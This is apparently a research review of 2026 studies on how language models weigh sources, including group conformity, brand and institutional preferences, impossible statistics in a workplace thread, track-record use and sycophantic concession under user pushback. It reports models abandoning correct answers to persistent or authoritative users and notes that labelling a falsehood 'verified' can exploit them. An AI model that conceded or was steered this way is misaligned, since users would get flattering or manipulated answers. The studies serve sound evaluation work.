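In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions from BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgements). A line at the end of the prompt reported what others had answered, for example that the user had asked nine domain experts and all of them had said no. Bajaj and Tiganj varied whether these others were friends, experts or other language models, and whether there were one, three, five or nine of them. Each group was unanimous, and a random draw made it right half the time, whatever its label, so following it could not improve accuracy on average.

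Larger groups influenced the models more, and experts influenced them much more than other respondents did. The table shows harmful conformity, the share of cases in which a model gave the group's answer when nine respondents were wrong.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.365 | 0.160 |
| StrategyQA | 0.390 | 0.155 |
| ETHICS | 0.639 | 0.387 |

Nine friends had almost the same effect as nine other models. The harmful conformity rate includes questions the model would have got wrong anyway, so it doesn't measure how often a model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. On BoolQ, the models got 10% to 12% of questions wrong on their own. Nine mistaken models therefore added only about five percentage points of error, compared with about 25 for nine mistaken experts.

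In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers, and each question appeared once with the human right and once with the human wrong. The tested models changed their original answers in only 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the questions and the human's label. When they did change, they moved to the human's side 91% of the time on BoolQ, 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS if the human was labelled an expert, but only 40%, 38% and 28% of the time if the human was labelled a friend. The models did not favour humans as such, since they sided with another language model more often than with an ordinary person. Bajaj and Tiganj never included an "expert" language model, so their results can't show whether the models favoured experts in general or only human experts.

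### Institutions, brands and repetition

Labels such as "friend" and "expert" are vague, and models can weigh them against some existing knowledge of trivia. *Whose Facts Win?* removes that knowledge by inventing both the facts and the sources. It gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed on one detail about a fictional person, building or company, such as a date of birth, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed when sources were added. When only one table had a source, every model became more likely to give that table's answer. When both had sources, 11 of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts, usually with government first. Newspaper circulation and follower counts also mattered, while a person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

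Repetition reversed this ranking. When two different social media accounts each supplied a table with the same detail, all 13 models favoured that detail over the government's version, with an average shift of 34 points. This may be reasonable, since two agreeing accounts are some evidence. But the shift was only 6 points when a single table named both accounts, which is the same evidence, and it was 30 points when one account's table appeared twice, which adds no evidence. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking.

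Agents that search the web also encounter real brands. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on pairs of items with the same content but different labels, asking which was better. Many of the preferences were sensible. For example, a model chose the item labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but 19% of the time for computer vision papers.

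Other preferences changed when the same information about a source was presented differently. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was identified by name and 53% when it was identified by its X handle. Models often treated an outlet's age in years differently from its founding date, which gives the same information. But they consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of recent citations. Khan and colleagues also had models choose among three real articles on each of 3,855 news events, one from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names while leaving the articles in place changed which articles the models selected. Telling the models not to be biased towards any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

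In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in newer models that ran their own searches for products, hotels and research papers. They worked out which websites each of twelve models favoured, then swapped the website labels on pairs of results that met the same requirements. In all three domains, every model chose an item more often when it had a favoured label, although a few of the hotel results could be due to chance. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the increase was 27 points for products, 20 for hotels and 14 for papers.

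The agents' preference for certain shops was partly a way of filling in missing information. When a listing gave no price, agents sometimes chose a favoured shop on the grounds that it is usually cheap. When Song and colleagues added the same price to both listings, the preference weakened by 3 to 28 points across the five models they tested, falling in every model, but most of it remained. Adding a note that the web address had no relation to the price had almost no effect.

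### Whether it is a mistake to follow a "verified" source

A model that follows a verified source may simply be reasoning well, since the prompt says that somebody has checked the answer and gives no reason to doubt it. Only the experimenter knows whether the answer is wrong. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) develops this view. It finds that models follow false claims from apparently credible external sources far more often than false claims from users, and follow the same source more often when the prompt gives it a better track record. On this view, deference to a user is partly a weak form of a general and useful habit of treating text in the prompt as evidence.

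Bayes' rule determines when the objection holds. With two possible answers and a source that errs equally often either way, an agent should switch if the source's reliability exceeds the agent's confidence in its own answer, and not otherwise. GPT-5.4 was right on 92% of Kumar and Chopra's questions with no note. If verified sources are right 95% of the time, always copying them would raise its score to 95%, despite some harmful flips. It would do better still to copy them only when it is less than 95% confident in its own answer. An agent that is 99% sure how many ribs humans have should keep its answer. Kumar and Chopra don't report confidence for individual questions, so we can't tell from their flip rates which policy the models resembled. The rates do show that the source cue has a large effect, which someone can exploit by writing "verified" in front of a falsehood.

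Bajaj and Tiganj's random draw does not resolve the objection either. The groups were uninformative across the whole experiment, but the models saw one question at a time and nobody told them this. For one model, Llama 3.3, we can check the size of the response against Bayes' rule. On BoolQ, nine mistaken experts shifted its log-odds by 7.97, which multiplies the odds in favour of their answer by about 2,900. Nine independent sources that are each right only 71% of the time would justify that shift. When the nine sources were other models, the shift was 3.70, which corresponds to sources that are each right 60% of the time. Neither accuracy is unreasonable, but both calculations assume that the sources are independent, which is doubtful for people with the same training and more so for language models trained on similar text.

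*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) used a more direct test, attributing wrong answers to a source that the prompt described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma adopted the wrong answers at rates of 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6%, respectively, and Claude at 2.6%, 2.1% and 20.3%. Both models responded to the stated reliability in roughly the right way, whereas GPT-5.4 changed little and Qwen3-32B followed sources of low and high reliability at similar rates. The paper does not call any of this deference excessive, because a source that is right 90% of the time is potential evidence, and judging whether a model deferred too much would also require knowing its confidence in its own answer.

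*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tests whether models shift towards a predictor's answer by the amount Bayes' rule requires. The questions had four options, and the prompt stated how often the predictor was right before giving its prediction. An accuracy of 25% is no better than guessing, so the prediction should have no effect, and at 0% it should rule out the predicted option. Qwen and Gemma moved substantially towards the predicted option in both cases, and moved further when the stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%. The objection does not cover this behaviour, because the prompt told the models that the predictor was unreliable. However, the study found this in only two models, and they may have favoured the option more because the prompt singled it out than because they trusted the source.

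Another way to answer the objection is to look for responses that no assumption about reliability could justify. *Whose Facts Win?* does this with its repetition test, because a second copy of the same account's table is not new evidence, however reliable the account is. The comparison between an outlet's age and its founding date also does this. The institutional ranking doesn't answer the objection, because when the facts are invented, a model has only the source to go on, and it is reasonable to trust a civil registry over a stranger on a date of birth.

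*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) looks at whether consulting a source raises or lowers a model's accuracy. The more competent a model was, the more reliable a source had to be to help it, and no rule based on the source alone was best for any of the nine models. For sources whose mistakes were near misses, five models had a range of competence in which consulting the source lowered their accuracy, however reliable it was. A rational agent with the same starting beliefs would not lose accuracy on average from extra information, because it could always ignore it.

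Models can also give a source's track record too little weight. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, models saw two sources with unequal track records. Three Qwen models identified the more reliable source 99% to 100% of the time, yet swapping the two records changed their final choices by at most 4 percentage points. Other models that identified the better source equally well changed their choices much more. When the prompt also contained a trusted check of the disputed fact, the stronger models returned to almost perfect accuracy.

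## How models judge the quality of evidence

When a speaker gives reasons as well as a name or title, an agent can judge the reasons themselves. It has to recognise which evidence is good and let that evidence affect its answer. Researchers test the first ability by asking a model about the evidence, and the second by changing the evidence and measuring how much the answer changes. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

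### What persuaded earlier models

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested five models of the time, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat, on contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. In each trial, a model read two passages from real web pages, one supporting each answer, and had to answer from those passages alone. A passage's win rate was the share of its trials in which the model gave the answer that the passage supported.

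In every model except GPT-4, passages that closely matched the question won more often. When Wan and colleagues added an opening sentence stating that the passage was about the question, the win rate rose substantially, although the sentence added no evidence. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect, and some of these edits lowered the win rate. The extra sentence should have made no difference, because the passages had already passed a relevance filter.

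The models were also poor at describing what persuaded them. When Wan and colleagues asked them to rate how convincing single passages were on a scale of 1 to 5, the ratings had little relation to the passages' win rates.

Kim and colleagues found that evidence which looked more authoritative, detailed, recent or experimental raised the stated confidence of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, but did not always make them more accurate. They also gave the models school mathematics problems with explanations that reached the right answer through incorrect working. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy rose from 8% to 84%, and its average stated confidence was 99%, almost the same as with correct working. It had apparently copied the answer without checking the steps. GPT-4o's accuracy rose less, from 24% to 54%, and its stated confidence fell from 92% to 83%.

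### A workplace thread with an impossible statistic

Later models respond strongly to a description of how somebody reached a figure. Pradhan and Goley tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 as assistants in a workplace chat. In each scenario, four sources gave different figures for a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease, and a senior colleague then asked the assistant for its best estimate. In the retention scenario, the sources were a senior partner, an investment bank, an executive at a customer company and an in-house analyst.

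Pradhan and Goley varied how the analyst presented the figure. The analyst gave only the number, described a plausible method with or without valid supporting statistics, or described a method that did not suit the task. In the most important version, the analyst described the plausible method but gave statistics that could not be right. The researchers also varied which sources agreed with the analyst, and ran more than a million trials.

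For retention, the analyst reports that 75% of 2,400 accounts stayed. The valid version gives a 95% confidence interval (a range that reflects the uncertainty from sampling) of 72% to 78%. The impossible version gives 74.97% to 75.03%. The standard error for this sample is

√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) ≈ 0.0088

so a simple 95% interval runs from about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would need about eight million accounts.

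The flaws in the other two scenarios are harder to spot. The advertising test covers 14 regions, and seven of them see the campaign. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven regions from 14, so the smallest p-value the method can produce is 1 in 3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reports 0.00003. In the disease scenario, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between two noisy measurements, although noise should keep it below about 0.75. This figure is better described as wildly implausible than impossible, because Pradhan and Goley mention published correlations of up to 0.87, which also exceed their limit.

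To measure how far a model relies on the analyst, they use the Source Preference Index (SPI), an adaptation of the weight of advice:

SPI = (ŷ − c) ÷ (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other three sources. The average replaces the agent's own first estimate, since the model has none. In one disease trial, the analyst's figure was 10.5% and the other sources gave 2.5%, 3.0% and 2.8%, which average 2.77%. Opus 4.5 estimated 8.5%, so its SPI was (8.5 − 2.77) ÷ (10.5 − 2.77), or 0.74. A model that averaged all four figures would score 0.25. The index is less sensitive when other sources agree with the analyst, so the main comparisons use trials in which none did.

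In those trials, a plausible method with valid statistics raised the SPI by 0.45 on average over a bare figure. The description of the method alone accounted for most of that increase. Adding impossible statistics raised the SPI about 74% as much as adding valid ones, though they would have had no effect if the models had treated them as worthless.

An impossible interval should arguably count against the analyst. A competent analyst would hardly ever report one, so reporting one makes the analyst less likely to be reliable. But it might be a typing error, and 2,400 accounts are still better evidence than a partner's impression. A model can therefore reasonably keep giving the analyst some weight, though giving the analyst more weight because of the interval is much harder to justify.

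In a separate test, Pradhan and Goley asked only which source the model would rely on most. The models chose the analyst in 76% to 100% of cases when the analyst gave impossible statistics, compared with 7% to 36% when the analyst gave a bare figure, so they were not just drifting towards a precise-looking number. Technical language moved estimates very little when it described a method unsuited to the task. Signs of the senior colleague's rank had almost no effect on the SPI, and disclosed conflicts of interest changed it by only 0.02. The cues about rank and conflicts were subtler than the "verified" labels in Kumar and Chopra's experiment, and they competed with a detailed account of a method.

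### Whether the models could have spotted the flaw

Pradhan and Goley also showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked it to look for problems as a statistical reviewer. Another model judged whether each review named the actual flaw. All six models found the impossible retention interval in 95% to 100% of reviews. Five of them identified the implausible disease correlation in 75% to 97% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. The models identified the problem with the advertising p-value in only 0% to 23% of reviews.

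The models mostly could not find the flaw in the advertising scenario even when asked, so that scenario provides little evidence about whether they fail to use knowledge they have. The other two scenarios are more informative. The next table gives the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the model's estimate. An equal share would be 25%.

| Model | Retention: no statistics | Retention: valid | Retention: impossible | Disease: no statistics | Disease: valid | Disease: implausible |
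|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

In the retention scenario, the analyst influenced Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 about as much with an impossible interval as with no statistics, which Pradhan and Goley call the rational response. When they asked Opus for the most credible source, it named the analyst in 98% of cases with a valid interval, 94% with no statistics and 52% with the impossible interval. The pooled figure of 74% does not show this partial success.

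The disease scenario is the stronger evidence that models can recognise an implausible figure and still be influenced by it. Five of the six models usually recognised the correlation as implausible when they reviewed it alone, but all six gave the analyst more influence when the analyst used it than when the analyst used the valid figure. A higher correlation normally means a better fit, and the models seem to have interpreted this one that way.

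### Reasoning that notices the flaw

The models sometimes note the problem in their written reasoning but then disregard it. In the disease trial above, Opus wrote that a correlation of 0.97 could reflect overfitting (a model fitting its own data too closely), but then listed the same correlation as one of the analyst's strengths.

Pradhan and Goley used another model to classify the reasoning of every system except GPT-5.4, whose raw reasoning is not available. In the retention scenario, Opus questioned the impossible interval in 15% of cases, Haiku in 24% and Sonnet in 29%. When they did question it, they still endorsed the analyst 65%, 77% and 48% of the time, respectively. In the other two scenarios, no model questioned the statistic in more than about 6% of cases. These rates are approximate. One of the researchers checked 100 traces by hand and disagreed with the classifier's labels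 in 19 of them about whether the reasoning raised a doubt.

Turning reasoning off made little difference. In the four models that allow this, the average SPI with impossible statistics stayed within 0.03 of the SPI with valid ones, with reasoning on or off. Longer reasoning did not lead these models to check the numbers unless the prompt asked for a review.

### Why a checklist lowers trust in sound statistics too

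A model that can find a flaw when asked might also do so if instructed to check its sources, so Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the system prompt. A general request to evaluate sources critically did not help. A request to verify that each source's statistics were consistent reduced the SPI for impossible statistics in all six models, but it also reduced the SPI for valid statistics. The third addition was a checklist of the kinds of flaw in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for the sample, with an instruction to give less weight to any source that failed. In practice, nobody could write such a checklist without already knowing what was wrong with the sources.

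| Model | Impossible statistics: SPI before → after checklist | Valid statistics: SPI before → after checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley describe the result as blanket scepticism, because the models that lowered their trust in impossible statistics also lowered it in valid ones. The isolated reviews suggest this happened because models asked to look for problems find them even in sound claims, as all six criticised every valid claim they reviewed. If such models are also told to mark down faulty sources, they will mark down good analysts too. The design of the thread probably made this worse, since the other three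 sources gave figures with no intervals or p-values to criticise.

The checklist seems to have helped the models somewhat in telling valid statistics from impossible ones, while also shifting overall trust in the analyst up or down depending on the model. The gap in trust between the two kinds widened in every model, for instance from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4. In Qwen and OLMo, the checklist raised trust in both kinds, so its effect was not blanket scepticism.

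### What the activations contain

Pradhan and Goley trained probes on the activations of Qwen and OLMo to see what the models represent while they read the thread. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They built each probe from a difference in average activations, as Kumar and Chopra did for source cues, and tested whether a probe fitted on one scenario also worked on another. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

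On new scenarios, the probe that separated suitable from unsuitable methods scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, while the probe that separated valid from impossible statistics scored 0.52 and 0.56. When the models saw only the analyst's message, probes for the statistics scored 0.87 and 0.88. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the thread suppresses a signal that is present when the models see the message alone.

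That conclusion goes further than the probes can support. The scores of 0.87 and 0.88 count a probe as successful even when it labels every case backwards, as some did when transferred to or from the disease scenario. If the models represented statistical errors in a general way, a probe should label them the same way in every scenario. The probes may instead have picked up surface features, such as very small p-values in two scenarios and a higher correlation in the third. Within the retention scenario alone, a probe on OLMo separated valid from impossible intervals almost perfectly, at 0.995, so the information was present in the model, but not in a form that carried over to other kinds of statistical error.

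In another experiment, Pradhan and Goley tested which words drive the estimate. They added noise to the model's representation of the analyst's evidence, then restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured how much of the original estimate returned. In Qwen, the results were nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics, so both seem to affect the estimate through the same mechanism. The effect was large when the analyst stood alone and close to zero when most of the other sources agreed with the analyst. A lone source with a well-described method is therefore most able to mislead these models.

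### Knowing a track record and using it

Detecting a false statistic takes some calculation, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested information that a model only has to read. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios and ran them on 13 models. In one scenario, a trusted record gives the location of a binder at 10:00, and two observers later disagree about whether it is in the upper or lower cabinet. The prompt also lists eight earlier reports by each observer. One observer was right in seven and the other in four.

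Recognition and use come from separate requests, so the model never sees its answer to one when it answers the other:

1. For recognition, the prompt asks which observer had the better record.
2. For use, the prompt asks which location the evidence supports better at 14:00.
3. The experimenters swap the two track records, leave everything else as it was and ask both questions again.

The effect of the swap is the change, in percentage points, in how often the model chooses a given location. A model that always follows the observer with the better record scores 100, and a model whose choices never change scores 0. The table gives this and three other effects for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

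| Model | Recognises the better source | Track records swapped | Separate observations | Event time | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 42.3 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 35.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 27.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 75.0 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 26.0 | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 58.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
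| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 20.0 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

The gap between recognition and use also appears in GPT-5.4, which scored only 6.3, while GPT-6 Sol reversed its choice every time. Occasional recognition errors do not explain the gap, because the effect stayed at 0.7 points when Zhang and colleagues counted only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had answered both recognition questions correctly.

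The recognition scores overstate how well some models know the sources' reliability, since picking the better of two unequal records is a fairly weak test of that knowledge. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, Grok 4.3 and GPT-6 Sol said the observers' records were equal in at least 99% of cases, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 4% and Qwen3.5-27B never did. Qwen3.5-27B also gave both exact counts correctly in only about 55% of cases.

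The recognition question also points the model to the track records, while the final question does not. A correct answer to the recognition question shows that the model can extract the information when asked, but the model may not have taken the records into account when choosing a location.

### Why a larger effect is not always better

These scenarios have no single right answer, so the effect of swapping the sources' records is not a score. Suppose an agent has no prior view about where the binder is, and two sources disagree. One is right seven times in eight and the other half the time, so the odds are 7 to 1 in favour of the location the better source reports. The agent should follow that source, and swapping the records should reverse its choice.

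But the agent should also weigh the trusted record from 10:00. If it is 90% sure that nobody has moved the binder since then, its odds for the original location are 9 to 1. A report from the better source that the binder has moved reduces them to 9 to 7, so the agent should still choose the original location, with 56% confidence. It would make the same choice after the swap, so the measured effect would be 0 even though the agent had used the track records correctly. A forced choice between two locations does not measure this kind of change in confidence.

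A firm belief that things stay where they are could explain a low effect in one model, but it explains Qwen3.5-27B's results poorly. Reordering the same paragraphs changed that model's choices by 44 points, and no belief about binders would justify that.

### Independent evidence, time and order

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models tell a new observation from a repeated one, by changing the reports one step at a time. One messenger passes on an observation, then repeats it. Next, a second messenger passes on the same observation. In the last version, the second messenger instead passes on a new observation by a different observer, which is the only change that adds evidence.

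GPT-5.4 came close to the ideal pattern. Repetition changed its choices by 2.7 points and a second messenger by 1.3, while a separate observation changed them by 75. Claude Opus 4.7 gave more credit to repetition, which changed its choices by 17.3 points, compared with 9.7 for a second messenger and 27.0 for a separate observation. GPT-6 Sol became 23 points less likely to choose the reported location when the messenger repeated the report. Zhang and colleagues do not explain this drop, but the model may treat needless repetition as suspicious.

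Repetition had a small effect in most models, which looks better than the results of *Whose Facts Win?*, where a repeated table from one social media account could outweigh a government source. The two studies used different models and materials. The prompts here also stated which observation each message came from, which web pages and chat messages rarely do.

How much independence affects a model's choices also depends on the other evidence. In a second test, which varied track record, evidence quality and independence together, separate observations changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points, compared with 42.3 in the test above. Raising both observers' records from four correct reports to seven changed its choices by 94.3 points. The model seems to have based its choices almost entirely on the observers' reliability. That is defensible when the alternative is two observers who do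 no better than chance, because independence adds nothing to reports that carry no information.

For the event-time measure, the later reports described the situation at either 08:00 or 12:00. A report about 08:00 cannot update a trusted record from 10:00, so a large effect is reasonable. GPT-6 Sol and Kimi-K2.6 came closest to treating event time as decisive, with effects of 99.8 and 87 points. The effect for Claude Opus 4.7 was only 25 points.

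Text order is the clearest of the four cases because a paragraph's position is not evidence when every event has a time attached, so its effect should be zero. A negative effect means that the model favours what it read last. The average can hide part of this bias. GPT-5.4 showed almost no order effect for reports about 08:00 but an effect of −26 points for reports about 12:00. Some smaller models had the opposite bias, such as InternVL3.5-14B, which favoured what it read first by 39 points.

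### Getting models to use what they recognise

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a different prompt could make three Qwen models use the track records. Just before the final question, they added text that contained no new evidence. One version was irrelevant filler, another restated the relevant facts in a paragraph, and a third set out the same facts in a structured record organised by source. The last version added a weighting principle to that record, an instruction to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence and the time of the events, and not to decide by text order alone, without specifying which answer to choose or how much each factor should count.

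The table shows the effect of swapping the track records and the size of the text-order effect, both in percentage points across all 500 scenarios.

| Addition to the prompt | Track record: Qwen3.5-9B | Track record: Qwen3.5-27B | Track record: Qwen3.6-27B | Text order: Qwen3.5-9B | Text order: Qwen3.5-27B | Text order: Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 16.7 | 41.8 | 26.7 |
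| Irrelevant filler | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 34.9 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Facts restated | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 | 26.4 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Structured record | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 | 26.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Record and principle | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 26.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Restating the facts made the two larger models use them more. Organising the same facts into a record added little to their use of track records, but it made both models about 10 points more responsive to separate observations. The weighting principle increased the use of track records by far the most. Some of this increase is the model following an instruction, since the principle names the factors that the experiment measures. Following the instruction may be enough for a developer who wants an agent to take reliability into account.

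The results on text order call for more caution, because irrelevant filler alone removed more than half of the order effect in the two larger models, perhaps by separating the last report from the question. Without the filler control, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from better-organised evidence.

The additions also had side effects. With the facts restated, Qwen3.5-27B was 26 points less likely to choose a report if a messenger had repeated it, whereas repetition had almost no effect before. The principle lowered the model's sensitivity to event time by 12 points compared with the record alone. Qwen3.5-9B still did not respond to track records, and every addition increased the effect of text order on its choices, although the principle made it respond more to independent observations. In a related test, track record still had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B when the prompt ended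 with the exact counts.

All three models had 100% accuracy both before and after the additions on scenarios where a trusted check had settled the question. The additions therefore did not reduce accuracy there, but this test could not show that they improved judgement. The disputed scenarios cannot show it either, because they have no answer key.

The weighting principle probably worked better than Pradhan and Goley's checklist because it required less of the model. The prompt already gave the track records as simple counts, so the model only had to take them into account. With the checklist, the model had to work out how wide an interval should be, or know the limits of a particular measurement, before it could decide how much to trust the analyst. A coding agent could calculate the interval with a tool first and then weigh the result, but neither study gave the models tools.

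## When the user disagrees

In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues asked ten language models classification questions, then challenged each answer with phrases such as "Are you sure?". The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) shows that the same kind of challenge can also raise accuracy. Lee asked four small open-weight models multiple-choice questions, then told each model that its answer didn't seem right and asked if it was sure. The model could write a reply of limited length before giving a final answer. MMLU and ARC in the table are sets of exam-style questions.

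| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

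The longer reply limit greatly increased useful flips and changed harmful ones much less. A test that cuts replies short, or counts only the right answers that models abandon, would miss most of this benefit. But the models had to give their first answer as a single letter, so the reply to the challenge was also their first chance to reason. A neutral request to explain the answer might have helped just as much, but Lee did not test one.

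Whether a challenge helps overall also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Accuracy rises if the share of right first answers is below

useful flip rate ÷ (useful flip rate + harmful flip rate)

For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with long replies, this break-even point is 76%, and the model gained accuracy because it started at 66%. OLMo-2 7B started at 77% on ARC, above its break-even point of 74%, and lost about a point, though a loss that small could be chance. A more accurate agent has more right answers to lose, so it needs a lower harmful flip rate to benefit from the same challenge. Uncertainty doesn't explain all the harmful flips, since Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of the right answers it held with at least 90% confidence.

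### Seven models under pressure

Real users usually say what they think the answer is, and often give a reason to believe them. Basta and colleagues tested how seven models respond when a user does this. From about 1,860 questions in law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics, they selected ones that each model answered the same way four times, with up to 150 it got right and up to 150 it got wrong. A simulated user then pushed the model towards a fixed wrong answer if it had been right, or towards the correct answer if it had been wrong, using the same words in both cases.

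The user applied one kind of pressure in each conversation:

- Assertion: the user only says that the answer is wrong, sometimes after mentioning an unrelated identity such as "manager".
- Claimed authority: the user says "I work in this field" or, at the strongest level, claims to be a recognised authority.
- Repetition: the user states the other answer up to five times.
- Citation: the user names a textbook that supposedly settles the point, without reporting what it says.

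A fifth kind, consensus ("everyone I've asked thinks otherwise"), appeared only in the customer-support experiment described below. The next table compares assertion with citation. As before, a higher d' means the agent is better at telling correct challenges from mistaken ones, and a negative c means it concedes easily.

| Model | Assertion: concedes to wrong user / right user | d' | c | Citation: concedes to wrong user / right user | d' | c |
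|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% / 40% | 1.63 | 1.08 | 14% / 70% | 1.58 | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% / 46% | 1.64 | 0.92 | 14% / 67% | 1.50 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% / 83% | 0.89 | −0.51 | 78% / 86% | 0.32 | −0.93 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% / 84% | 0.85 | −0.56 | 81% / 91% | 0.44 | −1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% / 79% | 0.68 | −0.47 | 97% / 93% | −0.45 | −1.66 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74% / 90% | 0.62 | −0.95 | 74% / 86% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
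| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% / 99% | unreliable | unreliable | 96% / 98% | unreliable | unreliable |

Only the two GPT-6 models were good at telling true corrections from false ones. Llama accepted nearly all true corrections, but it also accepted nearly all falsehoods, so its high correction rate is not evidence of good judgement. Llama also conceded more often than the smallest Ministral model, despite being many times larger, so size was not a reliable guide. Reconsidering the question does not explain these results, because when the user only asked the agent to double-check, Llama changed 4% of its right answers and no model changed more than 21%.

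Five of the seven models were more willing to concede when the user cited a textbook than when a user who stated no identity made an assertion. The shift in c ranged from −0.23 in GPT-6 Luna to −0.93 in DeepSeek. Citations also lowered d' in DeepSeek and all three Ministral models. The agents could not open the textbook and the user didn't say what was in it, so the citation gave them a reason to trust the user more but no extra information for judging whether the user was right.

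The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. A model that recognised the real titles could have used them as a clue, which should have raised d', but d' fell in four models. The design still can't separate the effect of a real source from the effect of a correct answer. That would require pairing both real and invented books with both right and wrong answers.

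For the GPT-6 models, repetition was more harmful than citations. They abandoned 21% and 25% of their right answers under repetition, compared with 14% under citations. But they also accepted 83% of correct challenges under repetition, and their d' stayed at 1.6 or above. Repetition lasted up to five turns and the other kinds of pressure lasted three, so part of the increase may come from the extra chances to concede.

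Stronger wording did little to make agents concede. Human raters scored how much pressure each statement applied, and in one-turn conversations only Ministral 14B clearly conceded more to stronger statements, with each extra point on the rating scale multiplying its odds of conceding by about 1.3. For the GPT-6 models, an extra point roughly halved the odds, although some of the comparisons had too few concessions to give a reliable estimate. When the pressure rose over three turns, agents were most likely to concede on the first turn in 55 of 56 combinations of model, pressure and question group. This is partly a selection effect, because the conversations that continued were the ones in which the agent was firmest.

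### Longer arguments

Persistence matters more when the user keeps making new arguments. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 play a sincere but mistaken user for up to 25 turns. It read each reply and chose its next move from 24 tactics, and it was told to introduce a new argument every time and never concede. Half of the 200 opening questions rested on a false factual assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and half on a stereotype. A conversation ended when the model being tested stated the false assumption or the stereotype as a general truth, which they call a collapse.

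| Model | False assumptions: collapsed within 5 turns → 25 turns | Stereotypes: collapsed within 5 turns → 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% → 97% | 41% → 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% → 92% | 30% → 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% → 74% | 9% → 21% |
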